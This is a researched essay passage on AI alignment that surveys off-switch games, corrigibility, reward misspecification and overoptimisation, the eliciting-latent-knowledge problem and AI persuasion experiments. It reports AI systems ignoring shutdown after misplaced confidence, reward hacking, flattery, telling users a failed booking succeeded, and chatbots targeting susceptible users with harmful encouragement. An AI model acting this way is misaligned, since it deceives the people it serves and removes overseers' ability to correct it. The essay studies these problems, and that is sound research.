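A designer might try to keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this made the robot defer more but produced less value for the human, and the loss grew with the number of options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from communicated preferences. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, so a learning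 method that gives a single best estimate without a margin of error is a poor choice.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

The woman is as competent in the last row of the table as in the first, and only the assistant's confidence has changed. A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it thinks it has learned all they can tell it. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

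This would be harmless if the machine had learned the woman's true preferences, but it can only learn preferences that it considers possible. An assistant that thinks she might want brevity, clarity or a high price will grow more confident in some mixture of these and treat her protests about the apology as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related weakness. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had other sources, such as the woman's old emails, a robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

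Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that receives a series of orders. An action's value to the human is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

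Removing some of the features from the robot's model made the robot obey less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still learned the right weights in the end. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving some out.

Some errors in the robot's model did no harm. One version of the robot used the weights that made the orders most probable, and its actions stayed the same whatever level of human error it assumed. The actions of a robot that combined the orders with prior beliefs could change with that assumption. The assistant with the letter is like the second robot, because it weighs the woman's decision against its own opinion of the letter.

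Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model has all the relevant features, some set of weights will explain almost any single order. Frequent failures suggest that the model is missing features, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

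Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that the trial would miss. Suppose a system records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It passes the trial because it correctly predicts every order for the good action, but it then performs the bad one forever. If the good action is shutting down, the system ignores the off switch after passing.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the system calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1. This system accepts what the human tells it about θ, but it calculates a higher value for the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so neither advice nor a shutdown command changes what it does. The 5% of cases that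 combine the error with θ = 1 lower the expected value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

The off-switch theorem does not cover this system because the theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about the human's payoff are correct. Carey points out that an off switch is mainly for when something has gone wrong with the machine, which is when this assumption is likely to fail. Forcing the system to obey shutdown commands raises the expected value of Carey's game to 0.9, but only if the system cannot avoid the situations in which the switch works.

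Each of these games has one human, and the machine needs to know how reliable that person is at that kind of decision. An average error rate for letter-writers would not tell the assistant whether to trust this woman about her brother. Serving both her and her brother would be harder still. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that impossibility theorems about voting apply once a robot serves several people with different payoffs. Each person may then have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want. The paper studies a game in which people must first make real choices for themselves, so that misleading the robot reduces their own payoff.

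### How far a wrong model of people distorts what a machine infers

Because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes, a machine that infers people's values from their behaviour needs an assumption about how people err. Nobody will get that assumption exactly right, so designers of control schemes need to know how much damage a slightly wrong one does.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their goals from their behaviour. Using the wrong model of a bias harmed the inference much more than the bias itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. Unlike an observer who knows about the short-sightedness, one who assumes ordinary noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to this person.

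The theoretical results are more divided. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the human model can produce a huge error in the inferred goal. For any record of behaviour in which actions vary continuously, there can be a person who acts almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goal the model gets badly wrong. However, this person departs from the model precisely at the recorded actions, which is more like a deliberate attempt to mislead the model than a human bias.

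They also proved a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond smoothly to what they want. Roughly, the condition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. In that case,

expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply choices distinguish between goals. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the goal. To test this, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed short of the pad. The more closely the assumed model resembled these players, the more accurately it inferred where they had been trying to land. This is encouraging, but the "goal" was a single number,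 the position of the pad.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models of human choice can tolerate. A model that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates none. A model that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best course of action for a person if that person chooses the best action more often than any other in each situation. But it gets the person's whole ranking of possible courses right only if it is wrong about nothing except β, the level of noise. None of the standard models tolerates an error about how much the person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

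In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can leave the inferred goal almost unrelated to the true one. For example, if someone values £100 in a year at £90 now, then gaining £90 today and paying £100 next year leaves them no better or worse off. An observer who assumes this rate can add that swap, or one of £90 million for £100 million, to the person's inferred goals without changing any predicted choice. If the person actually values £100 in a year at £91 now, the larger swap is worth minus £1 million to them, which could outweigh everything else they care about.

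Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. A very weak preference for an outcome and a very weak preference against it are numerically close, but a machine that acted on one instead of the other would do the opposite of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate's own results, however, cover worst cases. A sensible observer would not attribute secret million-pound swaps to anybody, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such goals in advance could restore some guarantees, as long as the true goal isn't ruled out too.

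For simple tasks, better models of people probably lead to better inferences, but nobody can yet certify that a particular model is good enough. A close fit to past behaviour doesn't show that it is. In Skalse and Abate's examples, the wrong goal reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, and the error appears only when the machine acts on that goal.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct move and lose one for each incorrect move.

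A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal and the player's next moves separately, then plans with those predictions.

They compared eight models of the human player, using recordings of five people in 18 sessions. The table shows three of the models. The prediction error is negative log-likelihood, as in the Centaur study, so lower is better.

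| Model of the player | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the highest score | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The model that only planned was too rational, as language models are when they predict people's gambles. The model that only imitated people predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated, and it built far more slowly than people do. The researchers chose piKL, which combines planning and imitation. An assistant trained with piKL cut the simulated player's moves from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

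Real people also needed significantly fewer moves with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

So an imperfect model of people can be good enough, at least where mistakes are as easy to see and undo as a misplaced block. The players also had a blueprint, so they did not have to work out what they wanted and could not change their minds about it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by having one model play the user and another judge whether the user's task is complete. The assistant would then learn to serve simulated users, and the differences between them and real users would affect what it learns.

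Computation also limits these schemes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game that come close to 63% of the best possible joint reward, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The methods prescribe the actions of both the human and the assistant, and real users won't necessarily follow them.

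### Optimising against a reward model

Developers already use a simpler scheme on a large scale when they train assistants to score well with a reward model. The reward model only has to describe what raters tend to prefer, not the preferences of any particular person. But it has to be accurate even about unusual answers, because training pushes the assistant toward whatever scores highest.

Suppose a reward model ranks honest drafts of the letter perfectly but gives its top score to any draft that flatters the reader, as one draft in a hundred does. The reward model would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly, far better than real reward models do. An assistant writes *n* drafts and sends the one with the highest score. In the table, the quality of honest drafts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a flattering draft has a quality of −2.

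| Drafts written | Chance that a flattering one wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | −2.0 |

Choosing among ten drafts helps, and choosing among a thousand is a disaster. The winning score only ever goes up.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised answers against the smaller ones and checked the results with the gold model. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the true score followed

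true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with noisy rationality. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the more usual way to train an assistant, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

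*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds it across all the main approaches.

A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that rates every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. Gao and colleagues show that purely random, well-behaved errors would slow the improvement without reversing it. A decline requires errors that favour particular kinds of bad answer, such as the flattering drafts.

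More human ratings would help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that any method can achieve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Beyond a certain point, optimising harder (a larger K) brings no further improvement without more data. The limit on improvement grows with the square root of a logarithm, so doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

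In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons contained no noise, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best improvement achieved. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

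Developers can't detect the decline from the reward model's scores, which keep rising. They need new judgments from people, but these can also fail to reveal it if people like the fault, as early users of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to.

### Written principles that rely on inferred intent

Developers also write down how an assistant should work out what people want. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider what the person wants right now, why they want it, and any unstated standards the answer should meet. It should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about their long-term wellbeing. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction and the likely unstated goals of developers and users. But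 it tells them not to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or imply, and to weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble of asking.

Either document would support keeping the apology in the letter, since the writer obviously expects the assistant to keep what matters most to her, even if she doesn't say so. But to recognize that the apology matters most, the assistant needs an accurate idea of this particular woman, and it may have only her draft and a one-line request to go on. When Claude can't tell who is asking, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. This makes sense for a question about dangerous chemicals, where a few of the people asking may mean harm. It is less useful for the letter, because most people who want a letter shortened would be happy to lose a rambling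 paragraph.

An assistant must also infer what developers want when their instructions don't cover a case. A company that deploys a chatbot to answer billing questions may never have considered how the chatbot should respond to a customer who mentions a bereavement.

Users can correct a wrong guess if they notice it, which makes errors easier to catch than in reward-model training. A programmer soon notices a web page that works the wrong way, but the woman may never reread her letter. An assistant that asked first would catch more of these errors, but the coding agents in Baumann and colleagues' logs rarely did. Training can also introduce errors. If developers have another model grade answers against the principles, that grader is also a reward model, and an assistant can learn to score well without following the principles.

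Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and stop AI systems, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. This request does not depend on Claude inferring human preferences. A machine that followed such a rule would leave its off switch alone even at 99% confidence, where the calculation in the off-switch game favours acting.

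## Schemes that need less modelling of humans, and the dangers of accurate models

Assistance games and reward models go wrong when a machine misjudges people, but some alignment researchers worry about machines that judge people accurately. An assistant that knew how much the woman wanted to apologise to her brother could keep that paragraph in her letter. If its training had rewarded crisp letters, it could use the same knowledge to work out which argument would persuade her to drop the apology.

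### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all. Their main concern is that a predictor of human approval captures only what people approve of with limited time and information, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on an invented city and inspect the results. If the AI knows only about trains and streets, a flawed design will look good only by accident. If it also knows how engineers judge designs, it may choose a flawed design because it looks good. Suppose that in both cases half of the designs are sound, and sound designs always pass inspection. If one in ten flawed designs passes in the first case, 91% of the designs that pass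 are sound. If nine in ten pass in the second case, only 53% are. The engineers would probably prefer the second AI, because 95% of its designs would pass, compared with 55% for the first.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. Avoiding human models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because engineers who reject visibly flawed designs and rebuild the system are also selecting, more slowly, for flaws they can't see.

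They also worry that a bug, such as the sign error in Carey's example, would do more harm in a system that represents human welfare in detail than in one that solves puzzles, because the first could end up pursuing what people most want to avoid. A system that understands people well is also only a small change away from one that manipulates them. If a system's goals include what people value, outsiders can control it by threatening those things. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

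### What a system loses without them

Kumar and Garrabrant list several objections to their own proposal. It isn't obvious how to use an excellent theorem prover to bring about a better future without telling some machine what people want. Human preferences also affect almost any task. Trains have to suit the people who ride them, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, as in the Outcome Pump thought experiment, and nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a complete specification without modelling the person who made it.

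Supervision is another difficulty, because people who check a system's reasoning as well as its output also teach it about themselves. Removing that supervision would keep the system ignorant of people but would also remove a safeguard.

Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide early. They expected systems trained on human text and video to be much more likely to model humans than systems trained in artificial worlds. Developers of the leading language models have therefore largely chosen to model people already, though they can still limit how much a system relies on its predictions about them.

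### Four ways to rely on them less

The most direct way to reduce the need for modelling humans is to build narrow technical systems. A program that predicts protein shapes from laboratory data doesn't need to model its users' minds. People still have to use their own knowledge of human preferences to decide which proteins are worth studying and which would be dangerous to make. This approach works only for tasks that people can specify and whose results they can check without the system's help.

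Another approach limits side effects. The system does its task but pays a penalty for changing anything else, for example

score = task reward − λ × average change in ability to reach other goals,

where the comparison is with doing nothing and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A robot that carries a box across a room would then go around a vase, since nobody can use a broken vase. The designers don't have to list everything people value, but they do have to choose the other goals, the comparison and λ. They also need to know which effects people want. The woman's letter is supposed to change her relationship with her brother, and a rule against large effects would count that against sending it. Kumar and Garrabrant add that such limits make most sense for systems acting in the real world, which will probably need to model people anyway.

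Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits how hard a system optimises. The system starts from a base distribution, such as the drafts a competent human editor might write. It ranks them by estimated score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. It follows that

P(draft is chosen) ≤ (1/q) × P(draft in the base distribution).

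If ordinary editors caused some disaster once in a million letters, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand.

In the earlier example, one draft in a hundred flatters the reader, gets the top score and has a true quality of −2, while honest drafts average 0. With q = 10%, the flattering drafts make up a tenth of those kept, and the average quality of the chosen draft is 1.4. With q = 2%, they make up half and the average falls to 0.3. With q = 1%, every draft kept is flattering. The designers therefore need some idea of how often the score is badly wrong, and a base distribution in which harmful actions are rare. The usual way to get such a distribution is to imitate people, which itself requires a model of humans.

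The last approach is to ask people more often instead of predicting their answers. An assistant could ask the woman whether the apology should stay. But it can't ask about every sentence, or she might as well edit the letter herself. Suppose losing a paragraph she wanted is ten times as bad for her as being interrupted. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that she wants the paragraph is above 10%. The assistant needs rough estimates of that chance and of how bad each outcome would be. It can know less about her than it would need to decide alone, but it has to know enough to suspect that a rambling paragraph might matter.

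### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Asking people works only if they know enough to answer. When they don't, they may have to rely on the machine's account of what is happening. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, examined whether training could make such accounts trustworthy.

In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the people still see a diamond, but the AI's internal model of the vault may represent the theft. Its developers want it to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is there, so they train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

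Two procedures would give the right answer in all those cases. The AI could report what its own model of the vault contains, or it could report what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when people are mistaken, and the developers can't label those cases correctly. The report considers many training methods and describes how each one could still produce the second procedure.

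The second procedure requires the skill that false-belief tasks measure. If Sally asked where the marble is, a machine using this procedure would tell her that it is in her basket. The better a machine models human beliefs, the more reliably it can pass training with this procedure, which supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. The argument shows that such a machine is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

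### Persuasion with personal information

If detailed knowledge of people is dangerous, an AI should become more persuasive when it has personal information about its audience. So far, the effect on political opinions is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Personal information shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points overall on a 100-point scale. The extra shift was below one point for every method of using that information, including giving the model the person's own explanation of their view and training it on data that included age, gender and party.

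Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised persuasion by 2.3 points compared with telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Some instructions based on psychological theory, such as to recast the argument in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

An earlier study seemed to show a larger role for personal data, but its evidence is inconclusive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates. When GPT-4 had its opponent's demographic details, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the pairs where one side did better. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the details, because it is with humans rather than with GPT-4 lacking them. In a September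 2026 correction, the researchers report that GPT-4 with the details was not statistically significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07). The estimated effect was still large, a 49% increase in the odds of greater agreement, so the study was probably too small to settle the question.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, apparently because it made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

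The clearest evidence that personal information helps an AI persuade people comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In its experiment, 240 people ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's demographic details and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

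People in that study noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy or more correct, so user ratings would have been a poor warning sign. The effect was larger than in the political experiments, perhaps because of the task. A person's attitude to risk is a good reason to prefer one stock to another, and few participants would have had firm opinions about three anonymous companies. Since several rankings were defensible, the study can't show whether the tailored advice left anyone worse off.

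People may also defer to an AI that knows nothing about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people in a fictional scenario, suggests that users are more likely to follow an AI assistant than an expert even without personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how close and how useful the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did, but personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information.

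### Training on users' approval

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue for a particular position. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested whether manipulation would appear without such an instruction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which earned it better ratings.

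In another setting, which resembled therapy, most of the simulated users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged the habit, while it treated the others appropriately. This kind of harm is easy to miss. If 2% of users are affected, a reviewer who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of encountering no affected users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned a subtler form of manipulation.

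The users were language models, and the researchers had made the susceptible ones easy to recognise, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. The GPT-4o episode of 2025 showed that rewarding users' approval may encourage flattery in a deployed system, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model targeted susceptible users.

Later work does show that training on real people's reactions can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used over 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. When a small Llama model used these predictions to choose among at least 12 possible replies, it moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, matching the much larger GPT-4o. The gain for leading models was under one point.

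### How fine a model persuasion needs

These results suggest that persuading people may require only a rough model of them, while serving a particular person well may require a detailed one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests the first claim most directly. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Revealing the right two facts would work, but revealing everything would lead a rational target to choose a different proposal, so the persuader needed to know what the target knew and valued. The researchers supplied this information in half the games.

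The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. Later targets were people, who followed either values the researchers assigned them or their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, had to find out | o3, was told | People, had to find out | People, were told |
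|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's state of mind. It then persuaded about half of the people with assigned values, giving them many facts but asking fewer than one question per game about what they knew or wanted. People also volunteered information, which made careful questioning less necessary. Those with assigned values almost never chose a worse option than the program would have chosen from the same facts, so they were not simply fooled.

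The bottom row is evidence against a strong version of the asymmetry, since knowing people's real values seems to have helped o3 a great deal. However, the 94% comes from 18 games and the 43% from 23, and the difference is not statistically significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. The information was also fairly crude, consisting of a few survey answers much like the profiles in the stock experiment. Williams and colleagues' chatbot needed even less, since it only had to tell susceptible users from the rest. In these cases better information made persuasion or manipulation more effective, but none of them required a detailed model of any person.

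The second half of the claim has indirect support. Language models predicted only about 2% to 11% of the variance in how individuals depart from the average answer, and they had trouble inferring from past posts what a particular user needed. But part of the contrast comes from how researchers measure success. A persuader can succeed by shifting the average even if it fails with many people, whereas an assistant that misjudges the woman's letter has failed her, however well it serves others. Many services also need only a rough model of the person, such as correcting her tax figure, while persuasion might need a very detailed one, such as when talking her out of an apology she has put off for two years. Nobody has yet measured how both persuasion and service improve as the same model learns more about the same people.

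If the asymmetry holds, keeping personal information from an assistant would give only limited protection against persuasion. It would make almost no difference on political questions, though it might help more with decisions like choosing stocks. Without that information, the assistant would also have little basis for identifying a rambling paragraph about a funeral as the point of the letter.
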